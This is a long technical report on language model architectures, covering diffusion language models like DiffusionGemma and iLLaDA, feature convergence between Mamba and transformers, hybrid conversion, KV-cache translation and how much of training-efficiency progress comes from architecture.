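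Block diffusion limits how many tokens can clash by dividing the reply into blocks and writing them in order, denoising each block with the finished ones as context. With blocks of one token, this would be ordinary autoregression. A model that denoises the whole reply together has to fix the reply's length in advance and can't simply reuse a KV cache. A block diffusion model can cache finished blocks, because they don't change, and keep adding new ones until it reaches an end marker. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work this way, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

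Another remedy is to let the model correct itself. A standard masked model never changes a blank it has filled, so it would be stuck with "red moon". DiffusionGemma starts each block with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of masks, and after every pass it replaces the tokens it has not accepted with new random ones. Since any visible word might be wrong, the network learns to reconsider all of them. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) notes that a later pass can revoke a token that an earlier one accepted. DiffusionGemma also feeds its last set of predictions into the next pass, so the network can use the fact that "red" and "blue" were both likely even if neither is in the current text.

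### iLLaDA: trained from scratch

iLLaDA, the successor to LLaDA, is the strongest evidence that diffusion can produce a capable language model without help from autoregression. Nie and colleagues trained the model, which has about 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, up from 2.3 trillion for LLaDA. It averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests, while LLaDA averaged 51.1. They also compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens.

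| Test | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, instruct | Qwen2.5, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average, including other tests | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

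iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 score about the same after pretraining alone, but iLLaDA is 10 points behind after instruction tuning. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen2.5 also went through reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not. Their explanation is plausible because the gap is widest in maths and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning tends to help most. However, iLLaDA was already behind in programming before post-training.

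Qwen2.5 is also an old baseline, dating from 2024, while iLLaDA dates from June 2026. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Qwen2.5's successor, Qwen3-8B. It scored 86.7 on GSM8K, 64.6 on HumanEval and 69.4 on MBPP, which is 5 to 15 points above iLLaDA. The two sets of tests seem comparable, because their scores for two other diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, differ by no more than about 3 points. But Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, three times as many as iLLaDA, so its lead does not show that autoregression makes better use of the same text.

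### DiffusionGemma: converted from Gemma 4

Google DeepMind made its diffusion model by converting the finished version of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. The conversion used less than 10% of Gemma 4's total training tokens.

DiffusionGemma could not denoise text at first. It learned to through supervised training on damaged blocks of text, but it still needed many passes per block and often repeated itself when given only a few. A second phase combined reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers, with training to reach those answers in fewer passes. This raised the average score on two hard tests by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. The model now takes about 12 passes to denoise a block of 256 tokens and one more to add it to the cache, which works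 out to about 19.7 tokens per pass.

A pass over 256 tokens takes 13.56 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, so the model writes

19.74 tokens ÷ 0.01356 seconds ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

when it serves one user. Gemma 4 takes about 4.9 milliseconds to produce a single token, or 204 tokens per second. Each diffusion pass therefore takes less than three times as long and yields almost 20 times as much text. This is possible because an autoregressive step leaves the processor mostly idle while the model's weights arrive from memory.

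Gemma 4 can also draft several tokens and check them together, which raises its speed to 303 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma is still nearly five times as fast, but its advantage shrinks when a server handles many users. The server can then keep the processor busy by working on all their requests at once, so processing every token about 12 times starts to slow DiffusionGemma down. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 begins to produce more text in total. Google had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large numbers of requests, so that threshold could change. For now, the speed is most useful to people running a model on their own hardware, or to services in which a quick reply is worth the extra computation.

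DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with the same weights. The table compares its scores in both modes with those of the original Gemma 4, all with reasoning turned on.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, denoising | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
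| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (technical support with tools) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

The middle column shows that the same network recovers most of the 19 points on AIME when it writes one token at a time, so its mathematical ability is largely intact and the loss comes from how it generates text. On the programming and customer service tests, most of the gap remains even then, which suggests that the conversion itself did some damage.

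Reasoning in writing raises DiffusionGemma's AIME score from 50.8 to 69.1. Its average AIME reply has 6,445 tokens and takes 391 passes, whereas an autoregressive model without drafting would need one pass per token. A model that writes 16 tokens per pass may lose some of the benefit of written reasoning when every step depends on the one before. This would explain why DiffusionGemma almost matches Gemma 4 on school maths but falls well behind on competition maths, and why it uses more passes per block on harder problems (9 on GSM8K and 17 on Codeforces, a set of programming contests).

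Other explanations are possible. Scores on GSM8K are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. DiffusionGemma's second training phase also made it more concise, so its replies on seven of the tests averaged 4,001 tokens, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. Google says the short conversion and the emphasis on speed both reduced quality somewhat, and the model still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word. A diffusion model trained for quality might lose less of it.

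Even so, DiffusionGemma scored well above other open diffusion models in Google's tests. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, which has 100 billion parameters, scored 39.4 on LiveCodeBench and 45.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is well below the 70.3 that Nie and colleagues report for the much smaller original LLaDA, so Google's test setup may not have suited the newer model.

### Writing in any order and revising

An autoregressive model must finalize its first words before writing the rest, while a diffusion model can work on the beginning and end of a block together. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* illustrates this with a request to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as the reasoning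 developed later in the block, so the reader saw only the right answer.

This difference matters only when the model has to answer without reasoning first. Gemma 4 can avoid the problem by reasoning before it answers, and it then scores higher than DiffusionGemma on hard maths. DiffusionGemma can revise only the current block, so if it finds a mistake from 300 tokens back, it has to write a correction, just as Gemma 4 did.

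Sudoku seems well suited to writing in any order, because the easiest cell to fill might be anywhere in the grid. DiffusionGemma solved no puzzles at first. After Google fine-tuned a small set of added weights on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% of them and needed about 11 passes instead of 41. We would also need the score of an autoregressive model trained on the same puzzles to show that the order helps. In practice, masked models tend to fill in blocks partly from left to right. Yang and colleagues saw less of this in their own model, Sigma, which does not use masks.

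### Sigma: noise on the word vectors

A diffusion model can also add noise to the vectors that represent words, instead of hiding the words themselves. Several groups tried this in 2022, but after 2023 new research almost entirely switched to masks and random words (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). One likely reason is that a 2023 study found a continuous model to be 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. Researchers have recently returned to the approach, and Nvidia's Sigma, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters, is the first large model of this kind.

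Sigma represents each token as a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions. It starts a block of 32 tokens as pure noise and removes the noise with the same method that image generators use. On every pass, it predicts the probability of each word at each position and averages the words' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. It picks words only at the end. In the painting example, the first guess would lie between "red" and "blue" at one position and between "sunset" and "moon" at the other. If noise has pushed the first position slightly towards "red", the next pass can move the second towards "sunset", so the model can settle on both words together instead of choosing one first.

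Yang and colleagues initialised Sigma with the weights of an autoregressive model and trained it on more than 300 billion further tokens. They compared the 8-billion-parameter version with the starting model and with a masked diffusion model that Nvidia had built in the same way. On six maths and programming tests, Sigma averaged 71.2, the masked model 70.2 and the starting model 69.8. The differences are small, and the extra training may account for some of Sigma's lead over the starting model.

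To get that score, Sigma used 256 passes for each block of 32 tokens, or eight passes per token, which is much more computation than autoregression needs. With 32 passes per block, it averaged 70.2. The researchers then trained a faster version to produce a block in eight passes. It matched the slow version on GSM8K and HumanEval, and the smaller model lost less than 3 points on MBPP. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Sigma averaged 53.3 on ten tests and the masked model averaged 52.9. But the masked model averaged 55.5 when it wrote one token at a time.

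Diffusion can also speed up autoregression without replacing it. In another mode, Sigma drafts 32 tokens with one denoising pass, then checks them with one autoregressive pass and keeps the draft up to the first token that the autoregressive mode would not have chosen. This produces the same output as the autoregressive mode, up to 4.2 times as fast. However, the conversion lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average in autoregressive mode from 69.8 to 67.5.

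### What it costs to train a diffusion model

Diffusion models need much more computation than autoregressive models to reach the same loss. An often-quoted estimate from an earlier study is 16 times as much for masked diffusion models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compared designs at equal computation, gives a figure of about 14 times, according to Wang and colleagues.

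Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters to find out what causes this extra computation. They measured how much computation each design needed relative to an autoregressive model with the same loss, at a budget of $10^{20}$ operations. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Design and scoring | Computation relative to autoregression |
|---|---|
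| Masked diffusion over the whole text, scored with the training loss | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they would fill the blanks | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Separate layers for finished and noisy text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The first improvement comes from fairer scoring, not a better model. The usual loss averages over all the orders in which a model could fill the blanks, including many it would never choose. Wang and colleagues instead revealed the correct tokens one at a time, always at the blank where the model was most confident, and added up the losses. This measure is more accurate, but it assumes one token per pass, so it doesn't count the "red moon" errors that appear when a model fills several blanks at once to go faster.

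Most of the remaining reduction in training computation comes from making the blocks smaller, which makes the model more like an autoregressive one. A model with blocks of four can write at most four tokens per pass, compared with DiffusionGemma's average of almost 20. Developers therefore have to trade training efficiency against generation speed. The gap between the block models and autoregression persisted in a test with three times the most computation used for the fits, but iLLaDA's training run took roughly 5,000 times as much computation as the $10^{20}$ operations in the table. Converting an existing model, as Google and Nvidia did, avoids most of this computation.

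### Learning more from repeated data

The extra computation may be worthwhile when text is scarce. An autoregressive model makes the same predictions each time it trains on a sentence, while a masked model's predictions depend on which words are hidden, and even a six-word sentence can be masked in 63 ways. Nie and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Prabhudesai and others and one by Ni and others, which found that diffusion models can overtake autoregressive ones when they train on the same limited text many times. In an extreme case, Ni and others' model kept improving through 96 passes over 1 billion tokens.

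iLLaDA showed a similar pattern in instruction tuning. Its scores generally kept rising over 12 passes through a set of 25 billion tokens, although without an autoregressive model trained the same way, we can't tell how much of this is due to diffusion. The evidence for pretraining also comes from small amounts of text, since 1 billion tokens is a twelve-thousandth of what iLLaDA trained on. If developers run short of new text but not of processors, this could become a strong reason to use diffusion. It is a weaker reason while they still have trillions of fresh tokens and computation is the tighter limit.

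### Commercial systems

Inception, a company built on diffusion language models, released its latest, Mercury 3, in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second, is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, and outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inception's Mercury 3* that it also beats GLM-5.3-Flash and runs four to eight times as fast as these rivals. The rivals are fast, inexpensive models that are less capable than their developers' best. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, likewise places Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

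Independent tests of earlier Mercury models give a better idea of the gap with the best models. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes that model, released in September 2026, as comparable to cheap models from the leading laboratories. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives it 12 points on the Intelligence Index, just below the median of 13 for models in its price range. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on what seems to be the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5's speed at 770 tokens per second, less than the 1,107 that Inception advertised but about seven times the median of 109.

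Google also tested the earlier Mercury 2, which at its highest reasoning setting beat Gemma 4 on AIME (91.7 to 88.3) and LiveCodeBench (79.4 to 77.1). But it trailed Gemma 4 on two tests that Google keeps private, by 79.1 to 96.3 in programming and 82.7 to 87.2 in maths. Private tests are harder to train for, though these may favour Google's own models. The results at least show that a diffusion model can compete with a good small autoregressive model on difficult maths and code. No published result shows a diffusion model matching Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026.

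## Do different architectures learn the same things from the same data?

Transformers and recurrent models trained on similar text seem to learn many of the same features and facts. The evidence comes from comparing the internals of trained models and from converting trained transformers into hybrids, which takes very little further training. The evidence is weakest for recall, since one converted model kept its scores on common-sense questions but lost a third of its score on finding facts in a document.

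### Matching features in Mamba and transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them for each token. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a digit, a word prefix or a theme.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and in a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

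| Where they looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from the method, since even comparing a model with itself gives only 0.81. Changing the architecture lowers the average by just 0.02 more than changing the random seed does. However, Mamba may have had a slight advantage because it has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered twice as many candidates for each match.

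The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. For more complex features, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the lower scores are not specific to Mamba. Still, the evidence that the two architectures learn the same features is weaker for complex features than for simple ones.

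*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more striking result from a larger comparison, but on weaker evidence. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M and compared features from the middle layer of each. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens on which both were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. They describe 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature.

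But Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Two equally common features with a score of 0.35 share only about half of their active tokens. Some of that overlap could be chance, since two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33. Features from a sparse autoencoder should be active much less often than that, but Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. Pythia's dictionary was also more than twice as large as Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches.

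A few features matched poorly. One Pythia feature responded only to the line break after a timestamp in a table, while its closest Mamba counterpart also responded to slashes in web addresses and to hyphens. Mamba's limited memory might force it to combine unrelated things like this, but its smaller dictionary could have the same effect.

Crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for two models, have a similar problem. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard version overestimates how much two models share when their internal activity is very different. That test compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, but the same error could affect a comparison between Mamba and a transformer.

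### Similar neighbours and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also compare which tokens two models place close together. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) did this for several models, including 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia. The overall arrangement of the token vectors was very different in Mamba and the transformers. Much of the variation in the transformers lay along one direction, while in Mamba it was spread over many. In the hybrid Jamba2, each attention layer made one direction more dominant, and the Mamba layers after it reversed the change.

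The models were much more alike in which tokens they placed close together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens and saw a high overlap between Mamba and Pythia. Both models also arranged facts of one type, such as people's occupations, in similar ways.

Pythia reached this similarity after only 4% of its training. By then, its neighbourhoods were about as similar to Mamba's as to those of the finished Pythia. A measure that levels off this early probably reveals little about what a model learns in the remaining 96%. The comparison also left out Mamba's recurrent state, where we would most expect a difference.

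These results bear on a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and even if some learn from images and others from text. One piece of evidence was that pictures close together in an image model's representation tended to have captions close together in a language model's, and this match was stronger for more capable language models.

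Larger models can score higher on such comparisons for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have learned. Longer vectors increase chance similarity on measures of the overall arrangement, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours survived. For a given pair of layers, the expected chance overlap between neighbours doesn't depend on the models' size. With k neighbours among n samples, it is

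$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 samples. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

Researchers disagree about how far the convergence goes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) linked all the samples in each model into a network of short connections and found convergence in these networks too, which would make it more than local. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that about 88% of the connections two models shared joined nearest neighbours, so the result adds little to the earlier evidence. But they found that the trend in the overall arrangement keeps its direction if researchers fix the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match. They conclude that the question of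 whether the overall arrangement converges is still open.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies little about recall. Two models can both represent Paris as more similar to Lyon than to a bicycle, even if only one of them can find a phone number in a long prompt.

### Turning a trained transformer into a hybrid

If most of a transformer's knowledge lies outside its attention layers, developers should be able to replace many of those layers without retraining the model from scratch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this to Qwen3 models with fewer than 150 billion tokens of training, and Google converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma with less than a tenth of its original training tokens. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer tokens to convert four Qwen3 models into hybrids that keep full attention in a quarter of their layers.

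They first trained a linear-attention substitute for each layer to reproduce the output of the original, using 320 million tokens. To decide which layers should keep full attention, they then mixed the two versions of each layer:

$$H_{\text{mix}}=\alpha H_{\text{full}}+(1-\alpha)H_{\text{linear}}$$

Every α started at 1, which reproduces the original model. They trained only these values, on 20 million tokens of long texts with hidden passwords, and penalised large values so that α would stay high only where full attention was needed. The layers with the highest values kept full attention. They then trained the hybrid on a billion tokens to match the original model's predictions, and on another billion tokens of longer text. The whole process used about 2.3 billion tokens, roughly 1/15,000 of the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3.

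The table gives average scores on five common-sense tests and on three tests that require finding information in a text.

| Qwen3 model | Common sense (original / hybrid) | Recall (original / hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 53.1 / 52.3 | 68.9 / 56.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 62.0 / 62.3 | 67.9 / 63.8 |
| 8 billion | 71.9 / 72.2 | 80.4 / 71.2 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 72.7 / 72.8 | 76.8 / 52.1 |

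Common-sense scores hardly changed, but recall scores fell by 4 to 25 points. The size of the drop depends partly on the design. These hybrids used an older kind of linear attention without the delta rule. With Gated DeltaNet layers and a different position encoding, the 1.7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 70.2 on recall, slightly above the original model. The smallest hybrid also improved, to 62.1, but still scored below the original model of its size.

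Which attention layers remain also matters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping evenly spaced layers gave a recall score of 65.7, compared with 71.2 for the layers Lan and colleagues selected. The common-sense scores were almost the same, at 71.8 and 72.2. Recall, unlike common sense, therefore seems to rely on particular attention layers.

### Translating one model's memory into another's

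*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, November 2026) left the models unchanged and translated what one had stored about a conversation into the format of another, so that the second could continue without rereading the text. One pair was Kimi-VL, which has attention in all 27 layers, and Kimi Linear, which has 7 attention layers and 20 recurrent ones.

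For an attention layer, the translation is a linear map applied to each token separately:

$$\hat y(t)=W\,[x_1(t)\,\Vert\,x_2(t)\,\Vert\dots]+b$$

Here $x_1(t)$, $x_2(t)$ and so on are what different layers of the first model stored for token t, and ∥ joins them into one long vector. Kvedaras and Rasymas fitted W and b on a few hundred conversations, then adjusted both until the second model's predictions were close to those it would make after reading the text itself.

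Translating from the hybrid to Kimi-VL worked almost as well as having Kimi-VL read the text itself. Kimi-VL found a hidden access code in all 100 tests with up to 32,000 tokens and in all 12 tests with 64,000. With 64,000 tokens, it started answering 18.7 times sooner than when it read the text itself. It scored 85.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 88.3% when it read the text, a difference within the margin of error.

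Translating in the other direction, from Kimi-VL to Kimi Linear, was harder because Kimi-VL has no recurrent state to translate. The translator predicted the inputs that each recurrent layer would have received and ran that layer's own update over them. At first, Kimi Linear got about 60% of the access code's digits right but recalled the whole code in only 9% of tests. The translator then used the first layer of Kimi-VL's cache to identify the exact token at each position, which raised recall to 99%. Kimi Linear still scored lower on the science questions than when it read the text itself, at 85.0% compared with 90.0%.

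Mostly linear maps are enough, which is impressive because it means the two models store much of the same information in related forms. But the models come from the same developer and share a tokenizer, so their training data probably overlapped. In the best results for both directions, the translator also had the identity of every token, so it did not have to recover everything from the stored context.

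Translation can carry over behavior as well as facts. After receiving context from Qwen3.8, Qwen3.5 refused to give the access code in 6 of 100 tests, although it never refused when it read the text itself. Both models are hybrids, and their recurrent states may be responsible. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) found that a hybrid without its recurrent state no longer kept to the language, persona and tone set earlier in the text, while a hybrid without its KV cache still kept to them but could not retrieve specific values.

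### Converted models inherit what they know

A trained model can be converted from one architecture to another with little additional training, which is good evidence that most of its general knowledge is in the parts the architectures share, such as the embeddings and feed-forward layers. An 8-billion-parameter model could not learn so much from 2.3 billion tokens if it had to start from scratch.

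Conversion is weaker evidence that the new architecture would have learned the same things by itself. It shows that a hybrid can work well with a certain set of weights, but ordinary training might not have found them. The hybrid starts with knowledge that a transformer acquired using full attention. During conversion, it also learns from the transformer's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. And since these hybrids keep a quarter of their attention layers, the results don't show that a purely recurrent model could retain the same abilities.

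Training models from scratch is a better test, though an average can hide differences there too. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compared the predictions of Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid token by token. The hybrid did better overall, especially on words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns and verbs. The transformer was competitive, and sometimes better, when the next token repeated earlier text or closed an open structure, such as a pair of brackets. Among smaller versions with a billion parameters, a purely recurrent model did worse on repeated text than the transformer and the hybrid, which both use attention.

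### Do interpretability tools work on recurrent models?

Several tools developed for transformers also work on Mamba. One is path patching, which replaces the activity along one route through a network with activity from an altered prompt and measures how the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues used it to study how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, for example predicting "Curie" after "Marie" if "Marie Curie" appeared earlier. A transformer does this with the same kind of two-step lookup it uses to copy a string, matching on the previous word. In Mamba, a short convolution combines the two words and layer 17 stores them in its state. This is similar to the transformer's method, but Mamba stores the pair one token later than it needs to, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why.

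Other methods have carried over too. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that in 2024 Paulo and others applied the tuned lens, which estimates a model's provisional prediction at each layer, to Mamba, and also steered Mamba's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activity.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) went further by looking inside Mamba's recurrent states, where it found intermediate conclusions in a form that many parts of the network can use. For instance, to name what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, a model first has to work out that the state is Washington. The study builds on research into whether transformers hold such conclusions in this form.

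Interpretability tools are still less developed for recurrent models than for transformers. Nagaraj and colleagues could download an autoencoder for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba, because they found no reliable public one for its middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, says that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods mainly on autoregressive transformers. It lists tracing causes through a series of state updates as an open problem. In a transformer, a researcher can delete one token's entry from the KV cache and see what changes, but a recurrent state has no separate entry for each token.

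## How much of AI progress has come from better architectures?

Replacing LSTMs with transformers was probably the largest single improvement in the efficiency of language model training between 2012 and 2023, and the benefit grew with the size of the training run. Architectural changes since then seem to have added much less, a factor of two to ten in total. Better data and reinforcement learning probably explain more of the recent progress, but companies publish little about what improved their best models.

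### Gains that stay constant and gains that grow

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed $10^{24}$ operations to reach a certain loss and this year's need half as many, the gain is twofold. Algorithmic progress usually includes better data and training methods as well as better architectures.

The gain from a new architecture can depend on the size of the training run. Suppose an old design reaches three levels of loss with 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units of computation, and two new designs reach the same levels with less:

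| Old design | Design A | Gain from A | Design B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 times | 100 | None |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 times | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 times | 10,000 | 100 times |

A developer who ran only the smallest test would pick design A, although B is 50 times as efficient at the largest size.

A scaling law shows where the difference comes from. If the loss falls with computation C as $L=E+AC^{-\alpha}$, two designs with the same exponent α differ by a constant factor. If the new design has a larger exponent, its gain over the old one is

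$$\text{gain}(C)=k\,C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}-1}$$

where C is the computation the new design uses and k is a constant. Design B's exponent is twice that of the old design, so its gain grows in proportion to C.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Jared Kaplan and others compared LSTMs with transformers in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but their predictions stopped improving within about 100 tokens, while the transformers' predictions kept improving with more context.

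In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation the switch saved. They trained three kinds of model, with up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text: a modern transformer, a transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form, and a single-layer LSTM of a type available in 2012. For each kind, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each amount of computation, after subtracting an estimated minimum loss of 1.9.

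The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. We can use the fitted curves to work out how much computation an LSTM would need to match an older transformer trained with C operations:

$$39.7\,C_{\text{LSTM}}^{-0.067}=74.9\,C^{-0.089}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C}\approx7.7\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.328}$$

| Operations used by the transformer | Computation an LSTM would need |
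|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 14 times as much |
| $10^{18}$ | 62 times |
| $10^{20}$ | 280 times |
| $10^{22}$ | 1,290 times |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 1,300 times for a typical large training run of 2023, at $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to a change in how developers divide computation between model size and data. Kaplan's 2020 paper advised spending most of the extra computation on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion.

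All the other changes they counted add a factor of 2.6, which includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that they took from other studies. The total is 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, which gives the transformer

$$\frac{\log 352}{\log 3360}\approx72\%$$

of the gain they could account for. An earlier study of hundreds of published models, which Anson Ho and others released in 2024, had estimated a larger total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Better data, improved tokenizers or errors in either estimate could explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

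The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used only about $10^{17}$ operations, so small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

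The experiments may have put LSTMs at a disadvantage, because their training signal reached back only 32 tokens, a setting from older LSTM research, and few researchers have studied how best to scale them. Other choices may have favoured LSTMs. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave transformers little chance to benefit from long contexts, and counting operations ignores the time LSTMs lose by processing tokens in order during training.

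Gundlach and colleagues left out newer designs such as xLSTM, so their result does not show that attention is hundreds of times as efficient as recurrence. Modern recurrent models keep up with transformers on ordinary language modelling at the sizes researchers have tested, so a well-designed recurrent network may achieve much of the transformer's gain over the 2012 LSTM.

### The choice of baseline

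An old architectural change can look like continuing progress if its benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had adopted a modern mixture-of-experts transformer and then changed only the size of their training runs, its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. This is because larger runs increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The same model would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison would show no progress.

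Using a more recent baseline reduces this problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3 times. But if the company had trained the 2026 design with only $10^{25}$ operations, the 2025 methods would have needed $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the measured gain came from using the new methods at a larger scale.

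Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress over periods this short, in which case scale would inflate their figures only slightly. It could inflate estimates that go back to LSTMs much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit until developers have enough computation to exploit it.

### Architectural gains since 2017

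The older and modern transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had nearly the same scaling exponent. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the modern components reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.1 at $10^{16}$ operations and 2.0 at the 2023 scale, although the second figure is rough because the exponents are rounded. Improvements also overlap, so their gains can't simply be multiplied. At small scale, the separate gains of all the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but together the changes gave a gain of only 7.9 times.

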